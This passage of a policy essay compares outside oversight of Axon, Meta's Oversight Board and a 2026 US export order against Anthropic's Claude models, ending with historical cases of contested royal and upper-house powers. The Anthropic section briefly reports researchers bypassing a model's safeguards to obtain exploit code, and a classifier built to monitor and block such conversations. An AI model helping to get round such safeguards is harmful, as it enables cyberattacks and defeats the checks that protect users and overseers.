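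The resignations of 2022 could have worked in the same way if Axon's engineers had refused to build the drones, but the public accounts of the dispute mention no such refusal. They do describe some pressure from investors. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes nonviolence, proposed that Axon stop developing the drones and complained that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice. Axon opposed the proposal and argued that drones could have replaced lethal force in 57 per cent of the fatal police shootings it had analysed, but did not explain the analysis when The Markup asked.

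Customers can act on published advice even when the advisers have no power over the company they criticise. The board's report on Microsoft is the best example. The US government was the victim of the intrusion and one of Microsoft's most important customers, so the company had strong reasons to satisfy it. Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security, and in June 2024 its president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. Microsoft had started a security programme before the report came out, so its response was not entirely due to the board. Still, although the board could not punish Microsoft, it had described the company's failures in a form that Congress and customers could use.

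At Axon, by contrast, the customers were police forces, and many of them wanted the products that the board opposed, so losing the approval of civil liberties lawyers may not have cost Axon many sales. To address this, the 2019 report had urged Axon to treat the communities that police serve as its real customers, but those communities don't sign the contracts.

Ryan Calo, a law professor who was one of the nine, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop". Axon's history partly supports him. *ACLU Comment on Axon’s Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras*, from the ACLU of Northern California, notes that California was considering a ban on face recognition in police body cameras when Axon made its 2019 decision. The board's advice and the prospect of a law may have reinforced each other. Axon had less to lose by giving up a product that a large state might soon forbid, and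 supporters of the ban could point out that even the leading manufacturer had doubts.

California's ban on police use of facial recognition took effect in January 2020 and expired after three years. Supporters tried to renew it with a bill that cited Axon's refusal as evidence (California Legislature, 2023). The ACLU of Northern California's *Pass the Freedom from Face Surveillance Act (AB 1034)* now lists the bill as inactive. Biometric Update's *California skeptic of facial recognition use by cops now sees an opportunity* reported that the legislator who had proposed the original ban also introduced a bill to let police use facial recognition in some investigations.

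Axon's voluntary promise outlasted the statute by almost three years. That counts in the advisers' favour, although a wider backlash against police surveillance also helped keep the promise in place. The same backlash led several large technology companies to stop selling face recognition to police. A law with no expiry date would have given California firmer protection, because Axon could not have ended it by deciding that the technology was ready.

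Even that law would have applied only within the state. Smith wrote that Axon was starting its tests in places where the use of face recognition was already expanding, and that it would apply what it learned to later evaluations, including in the United States. Friedman was more critical, saying, "They found an agency willing to go ahead".

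## Binding rulings and refusable advice: Meta's Oversight Board

Axon could ignore any recommendation its advisers made. Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove a post, but on wider policy it too can only advise. The Board often gives both orders and advice in a single document, so we can compare how Meta treats each.

### How the board works

Facebook, which later renamed itself Meta, announced the board in 2018, when it faced widespread anger over its handling of personal data and hate speech. The board chose its first cases in October 2020. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can take a case to the board, and Meta can also refer cases. The board chooses which ones to hear. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the board received 558,235 cases in 2024, eight of them from Meta, and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 cases.

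Board members judge whether Meta followed its own policies, values and human rights commitments. Under the charter, Meta should consider applying a ruling to identical posts in a similar context, but it decides whether this is feasible. Most full rulings include recommendations about the rules behind the case, and Meta must respond to these publicly within 60 days. Meta can also ask the board for an advisory opinion on a policy.

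Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, explains that if Meta dislikes a ruling, it cannot take back money it has already committed. Members also serve fixed terms. These protections are much stronger than anything Axon's advisers had, but the board depends on Meta to refill the trust as it runs down, and Meta can respond to rulings it dislikes by giving less next time. Meta put in $130 million at the start and $150 million in 2022, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta commits additional $13M to keep Oversight Board running through 2028* (2026).

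### Donald Trump's suspension

Fortune (2021) reported in January that the board had overturned Facebook's decisions in four of its first five rulings. By then Facebook had sent the board a far harder case, asking whether it had been right to suspend Donald Trump's accounts indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters stormed the US Capitol.

On 5 May the board ruled that Facebook had been justified in suspending Trump, but that none of the company's rules allowed an indefinite suspension. It gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty that its rules did allow, and accused it of trying to avoid its responsibilities by passing the decision to the board. The board had also asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company declined to answer several, including whether the platform's design had made Trump's posts more visible.

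Facebook obeyed within a month, setting the suspension at two years and publishing a scale of penalties for public figures who encourage violence during civil unrest. It also promised to carry out 15 of the board's 19 recommendations in full. One of them led to a crisis protocol that Meta introduced in August 2022 to give moderators more resources and clearer procedures in emergencies. But when the board asked for an open review of how Facebook's design might have contributed to the violence, the company agreed only in part and pointed to outside academic research.

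The board returned the penalty to Facebook and so avoided deciding whether a former president should lose his accounts permanently. This was prudent for a new body if overseers gain authority by making rulings that those they oversee can tolerate. In the same decision, the board demanded that Facebook follow written rules, which the company probably did not welcome.

Meta restored Trump's accounts in early 2023. In January 2025, days after he returned to office, the company agreed to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension. The board's finding that Meta was right to suspend him had not protected it from a president who resented the suspension, so Meta had reason to value the board's approval less than it did in 2021.

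### A request withdrawn

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Meta temporarily let users in some countries call for violence against the invading soldiers. Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram, and a Moscow court ruled that Meta had engaged in extremist activity. Meta asked the board for an advisory opinion on how to moderate posts about the war, but withdrew the request that May, citing safety and security. The board said publicly that it was disappointed.

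Meta's reason is plausible, since people in Russia with ties to the company could have faced prosecution. Meta also had a less admirable reason to withdraw its request, because a published opinion from the board might have criticised a policy that the company had already been forced to narrow. Either way, the board could not go ahead alone, because only Meta can request an advisory opinion.

The board later reached the subject through an appeal from a user in Latvia, whose post had condemned Russian soldiers and quoted a violent Soviet poem from the Second World War. In November 2022 it overturned Meta's decision to remove the post. User appeals thus get around Meta's control of the agenda, but each produces a binding answer about only one post, so this ruling did not settle what Ukrainians could say about the army attacking them.

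### Hun Sen and the limits of an order

In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, told opponents in a Facebook video that if they accused his party of buying votes, they could choose between the courts and a beating. Meta's reviewers left the video up because they considered it newsworthy.

On 29 June the board ordered Meta to remove the video, and Meta did so. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months, with a national election less than four weeks away. His Facebook page disappeared around the time of the ruling, and he told followers to find him on Telegram. Cambodia then ordered Meta's representative to leave and barred the board's 22 members from entering the country. Hun Sen returned to Facebook before the election.

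At the end of August 2023, Meta declined to suspend him, saying that a suspension would fall outside its normal enforcement rules, including those for public figures during civil unrest. Meta had written the civil unrest rules in response to the 2021 Trump ruling, in which the board objected that Facebook had punished Trump without a rule that allowed it. Meta was now giving the board a similar reason for not punishing another politician.

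Meta obeyed the order and refused the advice in the same case. We can't tell how much Cambodia's threats influenced the refusal, but Meta risked little by removing one old video. Suspending the account of a country's dominant politician could have endangered Meta's staff and business there, and might have led other governments to expect the same treatment. Hun Sen had also handed power to his son by the time Meta answered, so a suspension would no longer have affected the election that had made it urgent.

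### New rules in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. Meta had not obtained an advisory opinion from the board on either change. It is unclear whether anyone at the company told board members privately beforehand.

That April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported. It asked the company to study how the new hate-speech rules might harm LGBTQIA+ people and people outside the West, and to report on this every six months. It also wanted Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its rules. But in some of the cases it decided that day, the board agreed with Meta that controversial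 posts could stay up.

Meta answered on 20 June 2025 that it was assessing whether these recommendations were feasible. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a public list of its responses, still showed that answer in June 2026. By then, the rules that prompted the recommendations had been in force for almost a year and a half. The recommendations did not count as rejected because Meta had never refused them.

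Meta did consult the board about one part of the new approach. It had replaced fact-checkers in the United States with community notes, which users write to add context to one another's posts. It wanted to introduce the notes elsewhere and asked the board which countries to leave out. The board answered in 2026, warning of harm in places with repressive governments, political violence or large disinformation networks, and Meta agreed to follow the advice in part.

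By September 2026 Meta was planning tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) welcomed the decision to test before expanding, but said it was still waiting for a report on how Meta would assess the risks in each country. It also objected to Meta's mention of phasing out fact-checking, because people who write community notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. The board therefore had some influence over where and how quickly Meta extended the policy, but none over the decision to adopt it.

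### What the compliance figures count

The board says Meta has kept its promise to obey every ruling on a post. Gizmodo reported that in 2022 the board published 12 decisions and overturned Meta in 75 per cent of them. In 32 other cases that year, Meta concluded that it had been wrong after the board began considering the case. The board's 65 decisions in 2024 included 32 full reviews, two urgent ones and 31 "summary" decisions. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* defines a summary decision as one about a post on which Meta changed its mind after the board selected it.

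Nearly half of the decisions in 2024 were therefore about mistakes that Meta corrected before the board ordered anything. This suggests that the binding power works partly because Meta anticipates how the board will rule, as Friedrich's rule predicts. But the high share of overturned decisions is a poor guide to how often Meta errs, because the board chooses very few cases and looks for ones that raise a problem.

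Recommendations are harder to count. Meta reports its own progress on them, but the board's data team keeps a separate tally and asks for proof. The team's count for 18 August 2025 covers 315 of the 317 recommendations the board had made.

| Status of the recommendation | Number | Share of all 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows that Meta fully implemented it | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence shows that Meta partly implemented it | 47 | 15% |
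| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, but has published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left it out of its response or changed its meaning | 26 | 8% |

The board's headline figure at the time was 74 per cent, which counted recommendations that Meta had implemented, was working on or said it already followed. Four months later, the five-year review shortened this to a claim that Meta had "implemented 75%". Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave a figure of 80 per cent of 326 recommendations, including those whose feasibility the company was only exploring. Depending on the definition, Meta has implemented anything from a fifth to four-fifths of what the board asked. A high figure makes Meta seem responsive and the board seem effective.

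Even an accurate count would give every recommendation equal weight. Suppose the board makes nine minor recommendations, each worth 1 to users, and a major one worth 20. If Meta implements only the minor ones, it has implemented 90 per cent of the recommendations but delivered 9/29, or about 31 per cent, of their value. A single opinion can also greatly affect the total. The board's opinion on cross-check, a programme that gives posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removes them, contained 32 recommendations, a tenth of all those the board had made by August 2025.

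Meta has refused some important requests. According to an Oversight Board tracker, it turned down an early recommendation to publish its list of "dangerous" organisations and individuals, so users could not check whom they were forbidden to praise. In May 2026 it refused to create separate rules for AI-generated content. A month earlier it had agreed in full to audit the data that trains its hate-speech software, to help it better recognise hateful uses of emojis.

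Some of the advice that Meta accepted had large effects. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to people on its list of dangerous individuals. The word led to more removals than any other. After Meta relaxed the rule on the board's advice, the number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5 per cent. The board compared two periods with different news, so the rule change may not explain the whole increase. Meta also let users avoid a penalty for a first minor offence by completing a short lesson, and nearly 3 million people started one within three months.

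A recommendation can also be listed as a success before anyone knows whether it has worked. After the unrest that followed Brazil's 2022 election, the board asked Meta to develop a way to measure how well it protects elections. Meta reported in June 2025 that it had built one. In October 2026 the board's co-chairs said the company still published no figures that would let outsiders judge the results.

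### Less money and a wider remit

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. According to Platformer's sources, the company had cut funding significantly that year and planned to do so again in 2027 and 2028. Staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. One option under discussion was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms.

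The following month, the board's co-chair Paolo Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had committed enough money to keep the board running through 2028. He gave no amount, but Shopifreaks, a trade newsletter, put the figure at $13 million. In 2024, Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The new commitment kept the board open for longer, but was consistent with the report that its budget was shrinking.

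Meta says it needs to save money for its AI infrastructure, but the board costs too little for that to explain much. In 2024 Meta took in $30 million of revenue about every hour and a half. More likely, the company no longer thinks the board is worth the trouble, or at least sees no reason to spare it from wider cuts. The board has also stayed smaller than the roughly 40 members planned in its charter, with 21 at the end of 2025.

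Yet Meta widened the board's remit while cutting its budget. The board could at first review only removals, but later gained the right to hear complaints about posts Meta had left up. In 2026 it began a trial of reviewing decisions about whole accounts. It had been able to address Trump's account only because Facebook referred the case. The trial's first ruling came on 4 June. According to Particle.news' *Oversight Board Upholds Instagram Ban and Calls Out Failures*, the board upheld Meta's permanent ban on an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, whose owner had posted visual threats against a female journalist. The board also found that Meta had been slow to remove the threats and that its rules on banning accounts were unclear.

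The Board's latest public dispute with Meta began in October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Meta had removed the Instagram account of No Kings, an anti-Trump protest movement, and wrongly restricted advertising accounts belonging to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. The company blamed technical faults, while critics suspected suppression (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*).

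The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's safeguards should have caught both errors and that it was unclear why cross-check had not covered the No Kings accounts. The board had studied that programme more closely than any other outsider, but on this point it knew little more than the public. Its members responded with a statement rather than a ruling. Even the board's urgent procedure allows 30 days for a decision, and the midterms were two weeks away.

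### Has the board become more cautious?

The board has continued to criticise Meta and take on controversial subjects. In September 2026 it ordered the company to remove deepfakes of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). That month it also announced a case about allegations of electoral fraud in West Bengal. It issued 34 full and urgent decisions in 2024, up from 12 in 2022, so it was using its binding power more often.

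The board's requests show some signs of caution. It does not appear to have recommended suspending another national leader since Hun Sen, although it may not have had a comparable case. In its five-year review, it wrote that it had "learned to focus on using the powers and influence we have". It also appeals to commitments Meta has made for its own reasons. In October the co-chairs reminded the company of its 2025 pledge to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. This approach is sensible, but it works best where the board and Meta already want the same thing, such as restoring political posts that software removed by mistake.

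Meta's routine compliance has given the board a secure place in decisions about posts and probably helped it gain the trial on accounts. But compliance does not seem to have increased the board's authority in general. In 2025, Meta announced the largest change to its speech rules in years without asking for the board's opinion. Obeying hundreds of small orders since 2021 had evidently not made the company feel obliged to involve the board in a decision that Zuckerberg cared about.

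### Two readings of the same record

The board's defenders point out that no other large social network has given outsiders any binding power. Social Media Today judged the experiment successful because it had prompted significant shifts in Meta's policies. The board gave people whose posts were restored a remedy they would not otherwise have had, and its questions made Meta disclose how cross-check worked. Defenders can also reasonably say that it is better for Meta to refuse advice publicly than to make decisions it never has to explain.

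Critics think the board works on the wrong problems. In 2020, before the board had heard a case, media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan argued that it would have no influence over what mattered most about Facebook, such as how its algorithms promote posts and how it collects data. On this view, Meta tolerates the board because individual posts hardly matter to the company, and having a board makes it look as if someone independent is in charge.

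The record supports much of this criticism. Meta has complied when it was easy, and has refused or delayed on several matters where complying would have been harder, such as the Hun Sen suspension and the hate-speech rules. But the change in how Meta treats the word "shaheed" affected far more than single posts, and the cross-check opinion led Meta to give up some of the special treatment it offered its most powerful users. The board's influence extends beyond its binding orders, although Meta can decide each time whether to accept its advice.

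The board's survival is now in doubt, which further weakens the idea that it survives because it is harmless. Meta cut the board's budget even though it was harmless. When Facebook created the board, politicians and advertisers were pressing the company to show that it moderated posts responsibly, and a respected outside body could help. By 2025 the US government was hostile to moderation itself, so the approval of human rights experts had become less useful to Meta and possibly a liability.

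The terms that protect the board prevent Meta from ignoring a ruling, rewriting the charter alone or taking back money it has paid into the trust. Meta could still end the board, without breaking any of these terms, by adding nothing to the trust after 2028.

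## A government order withdrawn for conditions: export controls on Claude models in June 2026

Unlike Meta's Oversight Board, the US Commerce Department doesn't need money from the companies it oversees, and a company that defies its export controls risks criminal penalties. On 12 June 2026 the department issued an order applying those controls to Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The department withdrew the order eighteen days later, after Anthropic had added a safeguard and made promises about future models.

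### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that use it to defend computer systems. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

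Officials apparently also asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted these requests.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model "until further notice", according to News Times (2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Quartz (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it cut off access for everyone.

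According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain or use the models. He gave no technical details. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that one narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code.

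A senior administration official instead blamed the order on how the company had reacted to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both sides could be partly right, since officials can lose confidence in a company that seems to dismiss even a minor flaw.

Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it, which made this contest milder than the one at OpenAI in 2023. It had resisted more firmly when it reportedly refused the earlier requests, and on 23 June another company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government over the order. Anthropic also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process was transparent, fair and set out in law. It therefore objected mostly to how officials had used the power, and in the research on disputes between states, rules tended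 to survive objections of that kind.

On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, but kept the restrictions on Fable. He reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

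### An untested legal claim

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department fairly regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the order to Anthropic unprecedented.

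The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. The regulation covers a short list of countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has in effect exported it to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training). The department has treated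 cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the finished software. Engineers can do this with great effort, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

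Members of Congress also questioned the procedure, asking in a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

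Lutnick removed the most pressing reason for a court to settle these questions when he withdrew the order. If he had kept it in force for a year, a judge might have ruled that the department never had this power. By settling early, he preserved the department's claim to it, intentionally or not, and other developers still have to take that claim seriously.

### What the government got in return

The most concrete concession was a new safeguard, an improved classifier that Anthropic trained in collaboration with the government. The classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks risky ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The company reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),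 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so of the old safeguards too, the order improved safety only modestly.

Lutnick also listed three commitments when he withdrew the order. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, summarises them as detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for releases, and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic's public version is more specific. The company promised officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to tell officials about significant new ways around its safeguards, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and supply computing power for government research.

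Some of this predated the order. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. CAISI also reached testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI, according to the CHRO Association, a group for heads of personnel, and none of those companies had received an order like Anthropic's. The government could probably have obtained much of the access by asking for it.

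The threat that now backs these promises would have been harder to obtain. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. He kept his post and his department kept its power, so he could still act on that threat. OpenAI's directors also got conditions in return for taking Altman back in 2023, but most of them then lost their seats and could not enforce anything.

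The arrangement is weaker as a form of public oversight. As Spencer Fane points out, Lutnick's letter gives no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The specific terms of the commitments are also secret. Anthropic cannot be sure what would count as a breach, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government is enforcing the commitments.

### Was the order too costly to keep?

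The order's short duration could also be a sign of weakness. It took Mythos 5 away from defenders of computer systems as well as possible attackers. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme for defenders. Lutnick's first concession was to restore access for some cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, which suggests that officials recognised the order had hurt defenders.

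The order also conflicted with the administration's own policy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department had announced that it would rescind Biden-era export rules that would have covered model weights, because they burdened American innovation. Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory licences for AI models. By August, Senate Democrats were complaining of "unpredictable" governance (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*). More than 80 cybersecurity executives had signed an open letter calling the threat from Fable overstated. Each further week of the order would probably have brought more criticism and more lawsuits.

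But Anthropic was under pressure to settle too. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and investors would hesitate to buy into a company whose main product the government might switch off. US officials had also told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, so lifting them after a fix did not necessarily mean they had backed down.

The government's next move is better evidence. On 25 June, with Fable still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, even though it had judged that the model did not reach the company's critical threshold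 for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the White House cleared a wider release after technical tests and that OpenAI set the launch for 9 July.

The government started another dispute before the first was over, which it would hardly have done if it had concluded that it could not win. But this time it used a request instead of an order, which is consistent with an order being hard to maintain but useful as a threat. Suppose a shutdown like Anthropic's would harm a developer ten times as much as a two-week delay. The developer should then accept the delay whenever it thinks that refusing carries more than a one in ten chance of a shutdown. Even if officials would be reluctant to repeat the order, a small chance that they might is enough to make a request effective.

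OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree. It had already promised to follow the executive order of 2 June, and Altman had said the order "gets the balance right", according to Lawfare. A developer that expects regulation may also want to be on good terms with the people who will write it.

Some suspected that the order was retaliation. Early in 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. To settle that dispute, Anthropic would have had to give up a limit it had chosen to defend, whereas Commerce let it regain its market by fixing a safeguard. The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 also suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, though a hostile relationship may still explain why Anthropic got an order with 90 minutes' notice and OpenAI got a request.

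### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

The executive order of 2 June also created the first federal review of frontier models. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it asks developers to submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and the order forbids turning the review into a licensing scheme.

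The White House finished the detailed rules in early August but did not publish them, according to Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It showed them to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Those who saw the document could not scan or photograph it, so companies relied largely on memory, Axios reported (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). The rules contained no process for companies to report incidents to the public. They applied only to closed models, which developers keep under their own control (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, 2026). In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the rules, according to Stan (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The White House had still not published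 them when Conner examined the system in mid-October (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

Developers changed their behaviour anyway. OpenAI let the government review its Astra model before the September release, and Altman called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). A July CNBC report, carried in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), described officials deciding which organisations could use new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

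Think tanks with different politics reached similar conclusions. The liberal Center for American Progress argued that the June order had turned the review into licensing that was "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's June essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the action against Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirming its author's prediction of an involuntary licensing system. Both may overstate how settled the arrangement is, since a licence normally comes with published criteria and a way to appeal.

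By early December 2026, the Commerce Department was not publicly known to have sent another developer an order like the one it sent Anthropic. Such letters are private, but a second worldwide shutdown would have been hard to hide. The threat may have been enough to make developers comply, or officials may have decided that the consequences of carrying it out again would be too serious. Only a developer's open refusal would show which explanation is right, and none is known to have refused since Anthropic's models came back.

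The terms of any future bargain may also change. WilmerHale, the law firm that had investigated Altman's dismissal, advised AI companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to prepare for more congressional scrutiny in the coming year, think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and check that these matched what they told Congress and regulators. Companies that follow this advice may offer the Commerce Department fewer promises the next time it wants to withdraw an order in exchange for conditions. The department would then face a harder choice between keeping the order and withdrawing it without conditions.

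## What became of courts, upper houses and monarchs after a contested use

OpenAI's directors lost their fight only three years ago, and the Commerce Department withdrew its order in June 2026, so neither event is old enough to show whether a reversal permanently weakens a power. Some older institutions have had decades to recover. Britain's House of Lords rejected a budget in 1909, and Australia's governor-general dismissed a prime minister in 1975. Presidents in Russia and Pakistan kept judges who had defied them off the bench, but the judges later returned.

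### Powers that lawmakers took away

By convention, the unelected House of Lords left taxes and spending to the elected House of Commons. On 30 November 1909 the Lords' Conservative majority broke that convention by rejecting the budget of David Lloyd George, the Liberal finance minister. According to the legal scholar Barnett, the Commons declared this a breach of the constitution and called for limits on the Lords' power. The government wanted Edward VII to appoint enough new peers to outvote the Conservatives, but he refused until voters had approved the budget.

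The Liberals stayed in office after an election in January 1910 but now depended on Labour and Irish members. The Lords let the budget through that April, which undid their earlier decision but left their veto intact. The Irish members had their own reason to limit the veto, because the Lords had blocked self-government for Ireland in 1893. The Liberals fought a second election over the veto and won a promise from the new king, George V, to appoint the peers if necessary.

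In August 1911 the Lords accepted the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114, as UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911* records. They lost the power to reject bills about money and could only delay most other bills, by about two years at first and about one year since 1949. They can still veto a bill that would extend the life of a parliament, so a government can't use its Commons majority to postpone an election.

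The act took the power from the peers but left the membership of the House unchanged, the reverse of what happened at OpenAI in 2023. Many peers probably accepted this because they would otherwise have lost their majority as well, to hundreds of new Liberal peers.

No government has restored the House of Lords' veto in 115 years. The Lords' power to delay bills is weaker but has still proved useful. Ministers can override a delay, though UK Parliament's *The Parliament Acts* describes the procedure as rarely used. Governments often accept some of the Lords' changes because they would rather compromise than wait a year.

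Luxembourg's Grand Duke completely lost his power to refuse approval of laws within months of saying he would use it. Late in 2008 Grand Duke Henri, a Catholic, said that he would not approve a bill to legalise euthanasia. The constitution required him both to "sanction" (approve) laws and to promulgate them (put them into effect). The prime minister, Jean-Claude Juncker, announced that the word "sanction" would be removed, according to Catholic News Agency's *Catholic Grand Duke risks power by not approving law on euthanasia*. Parliament agreed by 56 votes to 0 with one abstention, according to JURIST's *Luxembourg parliament limits monarch’s legislative role* (2008). The amendment took effect in March 2009, just before the euthanasia law. Henri remained Grand Duke until he abdicated in 2025.

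Juncker's party had opposed the euthanasia bill, so many of the 56 agreed with Henri about euthanasia and still voted to take his power away. Members on both sides of the bill shared a clear view that an unelected monarch should not decide its fate. Weingast's theory of coordination usually describes how an overseer's supporters defend it, but here a shared standard united everyone against the overseer.

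### A king who kept his power

Henri's uncle, King Baudouin of Belgium, refused a bill on similar grounds in 1990, yet Belgian monarchs still have the written power to refuse. *Gender and the Monarchy in Belgium* (Brems 2020) recounts the dispute. On 29 March parliament legalised abortion in some circumstances. The next day Baudouin told the prime minister, Wilfried Martens, that his conscience would not let him sign and that he would abdicate if he had to. At Martens's request, he changed his letter to ask the government for a solution that would respect his conscience without obstructing democracy.

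Belgium's constitution let ministers take over if the king was unable to reign, a provision intended mainly for illness. When King Baudouin refused on grounds of conscience to sign the abortion law, the ministers used the provision with his agreement on 3 April 1990 and signed the law themselves. Parliament restored him two days later, with no votes against and more than 90 abstentions.

Martens had promised a change that would prevent a repeat, but Behrendt and Vrancken (2018), in *L'article 93 de la Constitution belge et l'impossibilité de régner du Roi*, report that it was never made. The difficulty of amending the Belgian constitution may be part of the reason. An outgoing parliament must first list the articles that its successor may amend, and after the election the new parliament needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. Baudouin had also tried to avoid blocking the law, and in a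 poll that week 52 per cent of Belgians thought he had the right to refuse on moral grounds. The government had little reason to push for an amendment when it had just shown that it could enact a law without his signature.

That demonstration probably weakened the power more than an amendment would have. Behrendt and Vrancken argue that the king never had a genuine veto, and that his signature now certifies only that parliament followed the proper procedure. According to Brems, Baudouin's brother and successor, Albert II, reportedly told ministers that he was uneasy about their plan to legalise euthanasia and asked them to find a solution. They would not discuss it, and he signed. Disuse of a power is usually hard to interpret, but here the king wanted to object and gave up when he found no support.

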